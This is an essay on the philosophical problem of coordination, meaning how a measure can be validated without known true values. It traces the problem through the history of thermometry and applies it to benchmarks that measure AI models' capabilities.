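# The problem of coordination and circularity in validating AI capability measures

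## Why checking a measure seems to need another measure

Researchers compare AI models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Suppose a research group publishes a new benchmark of a few hundred puzzles and says it measures reasoning. When a reader asks why anyone should believe this, the group gives four reasons: experts chose the tasks, scores correlate with scores on older benchmarks, the ranking of models looks right, and the ranking agrees with the votes of users who compare models' answers side by side.

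These are sensible reasons, and real benchmark papers rely on all of them. But each one persuades only readers who already know something about which tasks require reasoning or which models are good at it, and the benchmark was supposed to provide that knowledge. Checking that an instrument measures a quantity seems to require comparing its readings with the quantity's true values, yet people learn those values only through instruments. Philosophers of science call this difficulty, which is much older than AI, the problem of coordination. Their favourite example is the thermometer, because early thermometers gave different readings and nobody had an independent measure of temperature to check which was right.

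### What the four reasons assume

The experts' choice of tasks supports the benchmark if the experts can tell which puzzles require reasoning, and if puzzles that require reasoning from a person also require it from a model. The second condition may not hold if the model's training data included very similar puzzles. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) adopts the requirement from psychological testing that a test have both a fair sample of items and a theoretical justification for its tasks, its items and its definition of an error.

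Correlation with older benchmarks helps validate a new one if the older ones measure reasoning, but that also has to be established. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) uses this kind of check for a new way of testing mathematical ability. The new test's scores rank models much as three established mathematics benchmarks do, with correlations between 0.82 and 0.85, where 1 would mean identical rankings. This is good evidence that the tests measure something in common, but it doesn't establish what that is.

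People can judge whether a ranking looks right only if they already have some idea of the correct order. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) combined 38 benchmarks into a single scale of capability. In support of the scale, they noted that it puts GPT-5 above the earlier model o3, "as one might expect". A check like this would expose a badly flawed scale, but it is less useful when the scale and the expectation differ slightly, because either could be wrong.

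The votes support a claim about reasoning if voters reward reasoning. In *RSI Arena* (2026), which compares benchmark results with human ratings of ten models, the typical length of a model's answers correlates with its rating at 0.78. Longer answers may be better answers, so the correlation does not establish what voters were rewarding. Researchers still use such votes as a standard for judging benchmarks. *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges* (2025), for example, grades benchmarks by how closely they reproduce the ranking on Chatbot Arena, a public voting site.

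### Readings, and what people infer from them

Writers on measurement distinguish an instrument's indication from the measurement outcome, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* explains. The indication is what the instrument shows directly, such as the height of the mercury in a thermometer. The outcome is the value of a quantity that someone infers from the indication, in this case the temperature of the room. That inference depends on assumptions about the instrument and its surroundings, such as how much mercury expands with each degree.

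A benchmark's indication is the share of tasks that a model passes. The outcome people usually want is a statement about capability, meaning what the model can do across a range of tasks. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the inference from one to the other with a system that solves 15 of 20 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Someone might conclude that the system can also answer linear algebra questions from a textbook, or that it has reached the mathematical reasoning of a human expert. Anyone with the textbook can test the first claim, but reasoning is a construct, an attribute that people infer from performance because they cannot observe it directly. The paper argues that a claim needs more evidence the further it is from what was measured. On this view, the olympiad score may support the claim about linear algebra quite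 well even though it does not establish expert-level reasoning.

Calibration and validation are easily confused. The international vocabulary of metrology, the science of measurement, describes calibration as two steps (JCGM 2012). The first relates an instrument's indications to values provided by measurement standards, and the second uses that relation to turn later indications into results. For example, a technician might hold a new thermometer beside a trusted one at a series of temperatures, record the pairs of readings, and consult that table from then on. Validation means showing that the instrument measures what it is intended to measure. The Stanford Encyclopedia illustrates why this is a separate task with a questionnaire on English comprehension. A statistical model can assign a difficulty to every question and fit people's answers very well, but the good fit does not determine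 what the questionnaire measures.

Calibration in the metrologists' sense requires a standard with a known value. Nobody has a reference model with a known amount of reasoning, so calibration of the new benchmark cannot begin. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) contrasts benchmarks with rulers and scales on similar grounds: a benchmark measures an abstract construct indirectly, and no definite metric for the construct exists. The contrast holds for length, since anyone can lay two rods side by side and see which is longer. It is weaker for temperature, which people also have to infer from something else, so a thermometer is a better comparison for a benchmark than a ruler is.

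*Position* (2025) calls an AI evaluation reliable if its results are replicable and consistent, and valid if it properly measures the construct. A benchmark can easily be reliable without being valid. If the reasoning puzzles demand answers in a strict computer format, a model that solves the puzzles but muddles the format will fail on every run, and its score will not measure its reasoning. Reliability is easier to check because one can rerun the test and compare results without knowing any true value, but rerunning it would not reveal the problem with the format.

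### What the numbers mean

Even a valid instrument can give numbers that support fewer conclusions than they seem to. A cook can dip a hand in each of three pans of water and label them 1, 2 and 3 from coolest to hottest. These labels form an ordinal scale, which shows only the order of the pans. A Celsius thermometer reads 30, 60 and 90 degrees. Celsius is an interval scale, so we can say that the two steps between the pans are equal, but calling the second pan twice as hot as the first is meaningless because the zero is arbitrary. Kelvin is a ratio scale because its zero is not arbitrary. The pans are at about 303, 333 and 363 kelvins, so the second is about a tenth hotter than the first.

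Suppose three models score 30%, 60% and 90% on the reasoning benchmark. As indications, these scores form a ratio scale, since the second model passed twice as many tasks as the first. As measures of capability, they may only rank the models, and even the ranking assumes that models that pass more of these tasks reason better. Whether the two 30-point gaps are equal steps in capability depends on how the difficulty of the tasks is spread, which can't be worked out from the scores alone. Thermometry had the same problem, because the choice of fluid in a thermometer affects which temperature intervals come out equal, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. Two thermometers could therefore put the pans in the same order but differ on whether the steps between them are equal.

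### Circles, regresses and ordinary uncertainty

More data can resolve some doubts about a score. If the 20 olympiad problems are a random sample of such problems, a score of 15 out of 20 has a standard error of about 10 percentage points. With 2,000 problems and the same 75% score, the error would fall to about one point. This ordinary uncertainty can be large and can mislead people, but it is not part of the problem of coordination. Testing the system on 2,000 problems would give a precise estimate of its success rate on olympiad problems, but would not help show whether those problems measure reasoning.

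Circularity is a different problem, in which people use B to check A and A to check B. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives an example from the philosopher of physics Allan Franklin and his colleagues. Suppose an experimenter tests whether objects expand as they get hotter, and measures their temperature with a mercury thermometer. The thermometer works only if mercury expands as it gets hotter, so the experimenter seems to assume what the experiment is meant to test.

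Validating benchmarks can also be circular. *EQ-Bench* (2023) introduced a test of emotional intelligence for language models and supported it partly by showing a strong correlation with MMLU, a widely used exam-style benchmark. *Benchmark^2* (Qian, Huang and colleagues, 2026) evaluated 15 benchmarks using 11 models. One of its measures is the average agreement between a benchmark's ranking of the models and the rankings from other benchmarks in the same domain, on a scale from −1 to 1. EQ-Bench is one of the four benchmarks it compares with MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. A test supported partly by its correlation with MMLU is therefore now used to evaluate MMLU's successor. MMLU-Pro scored 0.65, the lowest in its group and below the 0.7 that Qian and colleagues treat as high consistency. This might indicate a problem with MMLU-Pro, but the score could be the same if MMLU-Pro were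 the only sound benchmark of the five.

The same work also contains a more directly circular argument. Qian and colleagues mark a benchmark down for questions that a smaller model answers correctly and a larger model of the same family misses, because they assume the larger model is stronger. They treat the fact that average scores rise with size within each family as validating their approach, but those averages come from the benchmarks they are grading. The argument is not completely circular, since a model's size is known independently of any benchmark, but the inference that a larger model is stronger relies on the scores.

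One way out of a circle is to bring in a third instrument. Franklin and colleagues suggest calibrating the mercury thermometer against one that does not depend on the law under test, such as a constant-volume gas thermometer. This removes the circularity in the experiment, but we then need to know that the gas thermometer is right. Checking it against another instrument raises the same question about that instrument, which leads to a regress.

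Metrologists routinely use such chains. The JCGM vocabulary defines a result as traceable if an unbroken, documented series of calibrations connects it to a reference, with each calibration adding some uncertainty. The reference may be a measurement standard, a procedure, or the definition of a unit that a laboratory has put into physical form. The chain can end there because metrologists have agreed that it does. Benchmark designers have no such agreement. If they check the reasoning benchmark against user votes, a critic can ask what validates the votes, and the designers have no equivalent of a national metrology laboratory to settle the question.

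### How researchers validate benchmarks in practice

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives the most thorough picture of current practice. The team began with 46,114 articles published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences in machine learning and language processing. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, and an automated screen with GPT-4o mini cut them to 522. From those, 29 expert reviewers kept 445 that each introduced a new benchmark for language models or substantially changed an old one. One main reviewer per article then answered a fixed list of questions about what the benchmark was meant to measure, its tasks, its scoring and its authors' claims. The team reviewed a random 46 articles twice. Agreement between the two reviews was only moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so the percentages below are somewhat uncertain.

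Of the 445 articles, 78.2% defined the thing they set out to measure. Around half of those definitions were contested, in the sense that the term has many possible definitions or no clear one. (The main text puts the share at 47.8%. The tallies in the appendix, 225 contested against 203 widely agreed, would put it slightly over half.)

Evidence of validity was scarcer, with 53.4% of the articles giving any. Even this count is generous, because the reviewers asked whether authors had assessed their own benchmark's validity, and an argument was enough. Bean and colleagues' examples include authors who used real programming tasks and authors who suggested that their design captured users' intentions better.

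Of the articles, 35.2% compare their benchmark with others of similar phenomena. But 42.6% of the benchmarks reuse data from existing ones, and when a new benchmark takes items from an old one, some of the agreement between them comes from the shared items. Another 31.2% of the articles count as having compared their results with a more realistic setting, which would be a check from outside the circle, but the appendix lists 119 benchmarks that the reviewers judged realistic in themselves and only 23 whose authors made a comparison. Just 16.0% of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, although this requires no true values.

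The review leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, and it stops in 2024, so practice may have improved since. But *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2025) asked a stricter question and found worse results. It examined whether the creators of 56 medical benchmarks had addressed how scores relate to performance in the clinic. For 45% of the benchmarks, they had not. For about half, they discussed the relation they expected but had no experimental evidence for it. For one, they had done a preliminary empirical analysis.

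## Coordination: linking a quantity to a procedure, from Mach to van Fraassen

Benchmark designers who want to know whether their scores track reasoning face roughly the problem physicists once faced with heat. In the early nineteenth century, physicists had good thermometers but disagreed about what the readings represented, and many wanted to know which thermometer showed the real temperature. In *Principles of the Theory of Heat* (1896), the Austrian physicist and philosopher Ernst Mach reviewed their work and concluded that this question had no answer. He argued that states of heat exist in nature, but temperature is a number that people assign to those states by a rule they have chosen.

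### Mach on what a thermometer assumes

Mach begins with the thermoscope, an instrument that reacts to heat but carries no numbers, such as a bulb of liquid with a narrow tube in which the liquid rises as it warms. Turning a thermoscope into a thermometer takes three choices, and Mach treats all three as conventions in *Critique of the Concept of Temperature*, an English version of part of the book. The first is to use volume as the sign of heat, although electrical resistance and the pitch of a note also change with heat. The second is which liquid or gas to use. The third is a rule for attaching numbers to volumes, which Mach called a principle of coordination.

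The choice of substance matters because substances do not expand in proportion to one another. The French physicists Pierre Dulong and Alexis Petit compared the volumes of different substances when equally hot, and each pair gave its own curve instead of a straight line. Two thermometers that use different substances can therefore agree in melting ice and in boiling water but disagree in a lukewarm bath. People cannot settle the disagreement by finding out which substance expands evenly, because that means expanding by equal amounts for equal steps of temperature, and they need a thermometer to tell which steps are equal. Mach was astonished that Dulong and Petit themselves wrote that hot glass departs from uniform expansion, and he asked what criterion of uniformity they were using.

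The rule for assigning numbers matters even when everyone uses the same gas. Under a rule that Mach names after Galileo, the temperature rises one degree for each equal increase in the gas's volume. Under the English chemist John Dalton's rule, it rises ten degrees each time the volume grows by a factor of 1.0179. Suppose we rescale both to read 0 in melting ice and 100 in boiling water. In a bath that brings the gas halfway between its volumes at those two points, Galileo's rule gives 50 and Dalton's gives about 54. The two rules put any set of baths in the same order, and no measurement of the gas's volume could show that one of them is correct.

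Galileo's and Dalton's rules differ on whether cold has a limit. If we extend Galileo's rule downwards, the gas reaches zero volume at about −273 °C, which suggests that nothing could be colder. On Dalton's rule, the numbers decrease without limit. Mach concluded that symbols may have properties that the things they stand for lack. Physicists now accept an absolute zero, but they base it on thermodynamics rather than on extending a line for one gas. This is consistent with Mach's view that only experience could show whether states of heat have a lower limit.

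### What constrains the choice

Mach thought the choice was a convention but not a free one, because a definition may turn out not to fit the world. Suppose we call two bodies equally hot when neither changes the other's volume on contact. If A and B each leave C's volume unchanged, it does not follow logically that A will leave B's volume unchanged, but experiments show that it will. Otherwise, we could not use equal numbers to represent equal heat in this sense.

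Some substances also fail. Water shrinks as it warms from freezing to about 4 °C and expands after that, so a water thermometer can stand at the same level in two baths that give different readings on other thermometers. When water at 3 °C touches water at 5 °C, both shrink. We can therefore rule out water thermometers near freezing without a correct temperature scale, as long as we accept that the two baths differ.

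Mach also wanted a scale that people in different places could reproduce. Mercury expands only about seven times as much as the glass around it, so the type of glass noticeably affects the reading. A gas expands 146 times as much as glass, so the container barely affects the reading, and gas thermometers from different workshops agree closely. Mach considered this a good reason to make gas the standard, but he denied it showed that gas expands in proportion to some real temperature behind the readings.

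His discussion of Isaac Newton shows how a check can seem to succeed. Newton wanted to measure heats too great for his linseed-oil thermometer. He assumed that a piece of hot iron in a steady draught loses heat in proportion to how much hotter it is than the air, timed the iron as it cooled, and calculated its earlier temperatures from the cooling times. This gave about 296 °C for the melting point of lead, compared with 326 °C by the measurements of Mach's day. Over the range where Newton could use both methods, the two agreed, and he took this as evidence that the oil expands in proportion to heat.

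Mach replied that nothing follows about whether the scale is correct. The oil defines one scale and the cooling iron another, and Newton had discovered that the two roughly coincide over a certain range. That agreement could not show that either one measured temperature. When Dulong and Petit repeated the comparison more precisely and over a wider range, the agreement broke down.

The French mathematician Henri Poincaré (1907), in *The Value of Science*, found the same difficulty in measuring time. Two successive swings of a pendulum cannot be put side by side for comparison as two sticks can, as the philosopher Bas van Fraassen (2008) notes in *Scientific Representation*. Physicists assumed that the swings took equal times, and corrected their clocks by assuming the same of the earth's rotations. Then astronomers said that the earth's rotation was slowing down, which makes no sense if a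 rotation is the unit of time. Their evidence was that the moon seemed to move faster than it should under Newton's law, and that the friction of the tides had to be using up the earth's energy of motion. Poincaré saw that they were in effect defining time so that Newton's law and the conservation of energy came out true. He concluded that no way of measuring time is truer than another, and that scientists pick the one that keeps the laws of nature simplest.

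### Reichenbach's argument

Mach and Poincaré assumed that physicists had something definite to put numbers on. In *The Theory of Relativity and A Priori Knowledge* (1920), the philosopher Hans Reichenbach asked how an equation comes to be about anything physical. Van Fraassen works through his argument in "The Problem of Coordination", a chapter of *Scientific Representation*.

A mathematician can pair the points of one set with the points of another because each set is defined independently of the pairing. Anyone can therefore check whether the pairing leaves a point out. The obvious account of coordination in physics is that physicists match symbols to things in the same way.

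When physicists match mathematical symbols to physical quantities, only the mathematical side is ready in advance. In the gas law PV = rT, which relates a gas's pressure, volume and temperature, the mathematics fixes how the symbols relate to one another. But there is no list of physical quantities, compiled without the help of physics, in which to look up what T stands for. A physicist who tries to identify that quantity will describe a thermometer, and the description will mention volumes and expansion. Van Fraassen makes the same point about length. Physicists match it to a rigid rod, but it is hard to explain what makes a rod rigid without already using the language of geometry.

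Reichenbach accepted that the coordination meant to connect a physical quantity to the mathematics also defines that quantity. He wrote that "the 'real' is defined by coördination to the equations".

Reichenbach denied that physicists could match anything to anything, because experience restricts the match even though it does not supply a ready-made list. His test was uniqueness, which requires different observations to give the same value for the same quantity. A surveyor who measures the distance to a tower with a tape, and again by taking angles from two points, should get the same result. If the results differ by more than the instruments' errors, something in the coordination has to change, although the disagreement alone does not show what. Reichenbach thought it meaningless to ask whether two procedures that agreed in their values had also reached the same item in reality. A reader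 who finds that question meaningful will think his test too weak, since Newton's oil and iron would have passed it for a while.

### Axioms of coordination and axioms of connection

The next question was which principles make a unique match possible. Reichenbach divided the principles of physics into two groups, as Flavia Padovani (2009) explains in *Relativizing the Relativized A Priori*. Axioms of connection are a theory's particular laws relating one quantity to another, such as Maxwell's equations for electricity and magnetism. Axioms of coordination are more general rules that we need before such laws can apply to anything. For instance, to speak of an electron's path, we have to treat the electron as one thing that persists over time, a principle Reichenbach called genidentity. To treat a force as a vector, with a size and a direction, we have to assume that vector arithmetic holds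 for forces.

Immanuel Kant had held that principles of this kind come from human reason and that no experience could overturn them. Reichenbach agreed that they make objects of knowledge possible, but he cited relativity as evidence that they do not hold for all time. In Newton's physics, Euclid's geometry was an axiom of coordination, part of the framework in which physicists described bodies. In Einstein's physics, the geometry of a region depends on the matter around it, so geometry moved to the axioms of connection, which are the physical laws.

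But if an experiment presupposes a principle, it is not obvious how the experiment could count against it. Astronomers design their telescopes using Euclid's geometry, then use them to support a theory on which that geometry is not exactly right. Reichenbach answered that the old principle need only hold approximately in the simple cases on which the experiment relies. Over the length of a telescope, the new theory's geometry differs from Euclid's by far less than anyone could detect, so astronomers can rely on Euclid's there and still find that it fails around the sun. This reply to the charge of circularity is important because it shows how people can correct an assumption using instruments that rely on it, but it works only where the old principle and its replacement nearly agree over the range that the instruments need.

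### Coordinative definitions and the rigid rod

In the autumn of 1920, the philosopher Moritz Schlick urged Reichenbach in letters to accept that his coordinating principles were conventions. Afterwards Reichenbach wrote of coordinative definitions, which are decisions about what a term in a theory will apply to. One such decision makes the standard metre bar in Paris the unit of length.

When we measure a table in Tokyo with a rod from Paris, we assume that the rod kept its length on the way. We could compare it with a second rod in Tokyo, but suppose that a force stretches every object by the same proportion as it travels, whatever the object is made of. The second rod would have stretched too when it was brought there, as would any other object we used as a check, so no measurement could reveal the force. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that Reichenbach therefore regarded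 the statement that a rod keeps its length as neither true nor false, but as a rule for using the word "equal" about lengths in different places.

The rule covers only distortions that affect everything alike. If a brass rod and a wooden one match in Paris but not in Tokyo, their relative lengths have changed, and physicists can look for a cause such as heat or damp. The convention also does not protect a theory from evidence. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hans Reichenbach (1891—1953)*, Reichenbach compared physics, geometry and coordinating definitions together with observation, not one at a time. Once people have settled on the rule for rods, they can measure whether the surrounding space is Euclidean.

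### Measurement in the early Reichenbach

Padovani argues that the problem of coordination already appears in Reichenbach's doctoral dissertation, which he completed in 1915, before he heard Einstein lecture. There the problem concerns measurement. On the usual account, which she disputes, coordination became a philosophical problem because of general relativity. The philosopher Michael Friedman, for example, holds that Reichenbach and Schlick were the first to pose it, while trying to come to terms with Einstein's theory.

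The dissertation's argument starts from the fact that laws relate exact numbers while readings scatter. If a physicist weighs a stone ten times, she will get ten slightly different results, because draughts, dust and countless other influences affect the balance. She then chooses a single number to represent all the readings in her equation. To justify the choice, she has to assume that the errors follow some stable distribution. Reichenbach made this assumption a fundamental principle of knowledge, alongside the principle that every event has a cause. An experiment could not establish the assumption about errors from scratch, because the experiment's own readings would scatter too.

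The principle returns in Reichenbach's 1920 book, where it determines when measured values belong to the same constant. Padovani argues that this principle and genidentity are more fundamental than the other axioms of coordination, because people need both before they can measure anything. In an unpublished manuscript, Reichenbach distinguished a further group, the axioms of order, which provide the framework for arranging measured values. On Padovani's reading, only these later became conventions. People can't make ten scattered readings belong to one quantity simply by deciding to, the way they can make a bar in Paris the metre. In 1924, after his supposed conversion to conventionalism, Reichenbach still listed induction among the principles that any statement of fact presupposes.

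The dissertation is good evidence that measurement came first. The evidence for the layered scheme is weaker, because the manuscript only sketches it and omits the new axioms. Either way, on her reading, ordinary uncertainty is more closely related to the problem of coordination than it first appears. Averaging ten weighings makes sense only if they are weighings of the same thing. Treating a model's average result over several hundred puzzles as a level of reasoning likewise assumes that the puzzles draw on one capability.

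### Operationalism and conventionalism

One response to the problem, operationalism, denies any gap between a quantity and the procedure for measuring it. It holds that the operations people use to measure a quantity determine what its name means. The American physicist Percy Bridgman stated this view most strongly in 1927, when he wrote that a concept is "synonymous with the corresponding set of operations". He accepted the awkward result that length measured with a ruler and length measured by timing a radio pulse are different concepts. He allowed physicists to use one word for both as long as the results agreed within experimental error, but he wanted them to recheck the agreement whenever they extended the word to a new domain.

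That advice is sound, but as a theory of meaning, operationalism makes every procedure automatically reliable. If temperature is defined as what a mercury thermometer reads, a working mercury thermometer can't be wrong about it. The reasoning benchmark would be valid by the same argument, but its designers could no longer claim, as they wanted to, that a high score is evidence about problems outside the benchmark. The philosopher Carl Hempel added that a new concept for every new procedure would leave science without simple general laws. The psychologist S. S. Stevens, who promoted operationalism in his field, treated operational definitions as open to improvement in light of new discoveries. This is more sensible, but anyone who improves a definition seems to have in mind something the old one failed to capture.

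Conventionalism is the more moderate view of Mach, Poincaré and the later Reichenbach. It holds that applying a quantity term to the world involves a choice that the facts do not determine, but it does not reduce the term's meaning to a procedure. Much of the meaning comes from the surrounding theory, so length can remain one concept with several ways to measure it. Poincaré warned in *Science and Hypothesis* against extending conventionalism to all of science.

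Realists, who think that measurable quantities exist independently of how anyone measures them, object that conventionalism cannot make sense of error and progress. Nineteenth-century estimates of the sun's temperature included both 27,700 °C and 10,000,000 °C. Mach thought such figures had no meaning, because nobody could use an air thermometer anywhere near those temperatures. Astronomers now calculate from the sun's light that its surface is about 5,500 °C, and they think this figure is right and the old ones were wrong. Realists also have a simple explanation for why different methods often give similar results, which is that the methods respond to the same facts.

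A conventionalist can answer part of this. Poincaré's astronomers gave up the rotating earth as their standard of time because doing so kept the laws simple, so a standard can improve without getting closer to a true value. Conventionalists have a harder time explaining why independently developed methods so often converge. Realism does not solve the problem of coordination either, because someone who is sure that there is a real temperature still has to find out which thermometer tracks it, and can only use thermometers to do so.

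### Van Fraassen's restatement

Van Fraassen reduces the problem to two questions, "What is X?" and "What counts as a measurement of X?", and argues that we can't answer either without the other. If we start by defining temperature, we can call it the quantity that thermometers measure, but then we need to know what makes something a thermometer. Or we can call it the T in the gas law, but T has no empirical content until someone connects it to readings. If we start with measurement, we might say that an instrument measures temperature when its readings depend on temperature in a regular way, but then we need to know what temperature is. Van Fraassen compares this to the hermeneutic circle, in which a reader understands each passage of a text through the whole and the whole through its passages.

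He responds by asking from what position someone poses these questions, and he distinguishes a view "from above" from a view "from within". The view from above belongs to someone who already has a well-established theory. A physicist today can use thermodynamics and the properties of mercury to explain why a mercury thermometer measures temperature, over what range, and how far it will be off. The theory determines which procedures count as measurements, so it explains the match between quantity and procedure. But thermometer readings helped to establish that theory, so the explanation cannot independently prove that the thermometers were right.

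The view from within is that of people working while the theory and the instruments are still taking shape. The early thermometer makers Mach describes had no theory of heat to consult, only their sensations of hot and cold, some skill with glass, and the knowledge that ice melts and water boils. With these they could make a thermoscope, notice where it conflicted with their sensations or with other thermoscopes, and adjust both the instrument and their idea of what it measured. Rudnyi, in a preprint on temperature, describes the same division as two stages of inquiry, one into a quantity's place in present-day physics and one into the history of that physics.

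Nobody in either position has to connect pure mathematics to a reality about which they know nothing. That task arises only if we insist on a starting point free of presuppositions, and van Fraassen thinks this demand creates the puzzle. Reichenbach came close to making this demand in 1920, when he set fully defined equations against an undefined reality. Van Fraassen argues that even Reichenbach could match the two only in a setting where something was already given. No scientist has ever had to start with nothing, so measurement is possible even though starting that way is not.

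This explains how measuring can begin, but people can start from bad assumptions and still settle into a practice that seems to work. Newton was looking from within when he found that his two scales agreed. Those who defend coherence as a kind of justification have to explain when such agreement deserves trust. The philosopher Hasok Chang sets out the difficulty for people in Newton's position as a four-step argument.

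Designers of AI benchmarks can take only the view from within, since no established theory of capability yet determines which tasks measure it. They can still start from resources such as tasks whose answers anyone can check and long experience of which problems people find hard. If van Fraassen is right, critics cannot fault a reasoning benchmark merely because its designers had no true values of reasoning to compare it with, since the first thermometer makers had no true temperatures either. Critics have to challenge something more specific, such as the experts' choice of puzzles.

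## Nomic measurement: how rival thermometers were tested without a known temperature

Suppose an instrument maker fills one glass tube with mercury, one with alcohol and one with water. On each tube, she marks the liquid's level in melting ice as 0 and its level in boiling water as 100, then divides the space between the marks into 100 equal parts. The three thermometers agree at 0 and 100 because she marked them that way. But in a bath where the mercury thermometer reads 50, the alcohol one reads 44 and the water one reads 26. In a cooler bath where the mercury thermometer reads 25, the alcohol one reads 22 and the water one reads 5.

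These figures look like errors in the alcohol and water thermometers only because the mercury reading came first. In a bath where the alcohol thermometer reads 50, the mercury thermometer reads about 56, so mercury now appears to read high. If the bath has one real temperature, at most one of the three thermometers shows it, and the maker has no fourth instrument that she knows to be right.

Hasok Chang calls this the problem of nomic measurement in his book *Inventing Temperature* (2004). "Nomic" means that the measurement relies on a law. NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of course notes on the book, has the argument in four steps:

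1. We want to measure a quantity X, such as temperature.
2. We cannot observe X directly, so we infer it from something we can observe, Y, such as the height of a column of liquid.
3. The inference needs a law that gives X as a function of Y, or X = f(Y).
4. We cannot discover or test the form of f by experiment, because we would have to know the values of X as well as those of Y.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats "the problem of nomic measurement" as another name for the problem of coordination. Chang's version is useful because it specifies exactly what is missing: the shape of f. The instrument maker chose a shape when she divided her tubes into equal parts. She assumed that each of her three liquids is at 50 when it is halfway between the two marks, but this cannot be true of all three.

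### How far each step holds

The argument assumes that X exists. Operationalists and conventionalists would deny that there is a true f to find, so the problem arises only for realists.

We can observe temperature directly, but only roughly. Anyone can feel that a stove is hot, but touch doesn't provide numbers, and it sometimes gets even the order wrong. Isaac (2019) points out in *Epistemic Loops and Measurement Realism* that caves are warmer in summer than in winter, although they feel colder then. Chang treats observability as a matter of degree. He counts as observation any reliable determination that starts from sensation, so a good thermometer makes temperature more observable than it was before. That is a reasonable view, but it doesn't help an instrument maker who still has to find out which of her thermometers is reliable.

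To order baths from cool to hot, we need only a liquid that always rises as the bath gets hotter, though the water in Mach's thermometer failed to do even this. To say that two steps of temperature are equal, we also need the exact shape of f. The two fixed points give only two values of f, and thermometer makers usually assumed a straight line between them.

Experimenters tried to get round the last step, since nobody could compare a thermometer's readings with the real temperatures. The Genevan natural philosopher Jean-André De Luc tried to calculate what the temperature of a particular bath must be, without measuring it. The French experimentalist Henri Victor Regnault looked for a test that a thermometer could fail whatever the real temperature was.

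### De Luc's mixtures

De Luc, who published his results in 1772, wanted a water bath whose temperature he could calculate. If we mix equal weights of water at the freezing point, defined as 0, and water at the boiling point, defined as 100, in an insulated vessel, the cold water gains the heat that the hot water loses. If each degree takes the same amount of heat, the mixture must end up at 50, and a thermometer that shows anything else is wrong. Other proportions give other points on the scale. Three parts of freezing water to one part of boiling water should give 25.

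De Luc's scale ran from 0 at freezing to 80 at boiling, so he calculated that a mixture of equal weights of freezing and boiling water should be at 40.0. The mercury thermometer came closest, at 38.6, followed by olive oil at 37.8, camomile oil at 37.2, thyme oil at 37.0, saturated salt water at 34.9, alcohol at 33.7 and water at 19.2. De Luc wrote that "certainly nature gave us this mineral for making thermometers".

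He also worked up the scale in steps of five calculated degrees. Over the five degrees just above melting ice, the mercury thermometer rose by 4.6 of its own degrees, and over the five just below boiling it rose by 5.3. By this test, even mercury expands faster as it gets hotter. That need not matter much in practice, because the table can be used to correct a mercury thermometer's readings, for example from 38.6 to 40.

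If this works, Chang's last step is false, because De Luc got values of X from two assumptions about heat rather than from a thermometer. He assumed that no heat escaped or appeared while the water was mixing, and that water has a constant specific heat, meaning that warming a given amount of water by one degree takes the same amount of heat at any starting temperature.

### Dalton's objection

In *New System of Chemical Philosophy* (1808), Dalton attacked the assumption that the specific heat of water is the same at all temperatures. Until someone settled whether this was true, he wrote, it was "of little use" to mix hot and cold water to find the true mean temperature.

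Dalton had a physical reason to think that water's heat capacity changes with temperature. When equal weights of freezing and boiling water mix, the total volume shrinks by about a ninetieth. Air gives out heat when compressed, and Dalton thought that water must do the same when it shrinks, which would make the mixture hotter than the halfway point. De Luc's mixture read about 119 on the Fahrenheit scale, where the arithmetic gives 122, and he concluded that mercury reads three degrees low in the middle of the scale. Dalton thought the mixture was already past the middle, so the true midpoint had to read below 119, and he put it at about 110 on an ordinary mercury thermometer. The same experiment therefore gave an error of 3 degrees or of 12, depending on whether one assumed that water's heat capacity was constant.

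The obvious way to test whether water's specific heat is constant requires a thermometer, because the experimenter has to heat the water through equal steps of temperature and check whether each step takes the same amount of heat. Dalton complained that people who had measured specific heats by mixing assumed both that specific heat is constant and that the mercury thermometer is accurate. De Luc had relied on constant specific heat to test the thermometer, which these experimenters were using to measure specific heat.

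Dalton tried to get further by melting ice in thirty times its weight of water, at three starting temperatures. He calculated how much heat the melting took, in degrees of the ordinary mercury scale. Water that started at 212 °F cooled to 200.5, so the thirty parts of water lost 11.5 degrees each, or 345 in all. The one part that had been ice gained 168.5 degrees in warming from 32, which leaves 176.5 for the melting itself. The same calculation gives 150 for water starting at 130 °F and 128 for water starting at 50 °F. Melting should take the same heat every time, so Dalton concluded that a degree near the bottom of the mercury scale represents more heat than a degree near the top. The modern figure is about 143 degrees. His results look more like the effect of heat exchange with the room, since a vessel near boiling loses heat while the ice melts, and one colder than the room gains some.

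Dalton also saw that a thermometer could pass De Luc's test because two errors cancelled. Suppose hot water needs more heat per degree than cold water does, so the mixture is really at 53. Suppose mercury also expands faster as it gets hotter, so it reads 50 at a real 53. The thermometer then gives the reading De Luc calculated, even though he was wrong about the water and the mercury expands unevenly. Adair Crawford, who had used mixtures to defend the ordinary thermometer, admitted that this might happen. Dalton thought it had happened to Crawford to some extent.

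We now know that the specific heat of water varies by only about 1% between freezing and boiling, so De Luc's assumption was nearly right and Dalton's midpoint was far off. But people learned this with better thermometers than either man had, so the objection still holds for what De Luc's experiment could establish in 1772.

### Why theories of heat did not help

A good theory of heat might have predicted how water or mercury should behave, but the available theories, most of which treated heat as a fluid called caloric, made different predictions. In 1803 the French mineralogist René-Just Haüy argued that some of the caloric entering a body pushes its molecules apart, and only the rest raises its temperature. Molecules in a cold body are closer together and attract each other more strongly, so a cold body should need more caloric for each degree of warming. His theory implied that De Luc's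 mixture was cooler than halfway between its two starting temperatures, while Dalton's implied that it was hotter.

Pierre-Simon Laplace argued in 1821 that gases give the true scale of temperature. He assumed that the pressure P of a gas is proportional to ρ²c² and its temperature T to ρc², where ρ is the gas's density and c is the amount of free caloric in each molecule. Dividing P by T eliminates c and shows that P is proportional to ρT. At a fixed pressure, the volume of a gas must then grow in proportion to its temperature. The algebra is sound, but both assumptions were guesses about caloric, a fluid that nobody had observed and that physicists later gave up.

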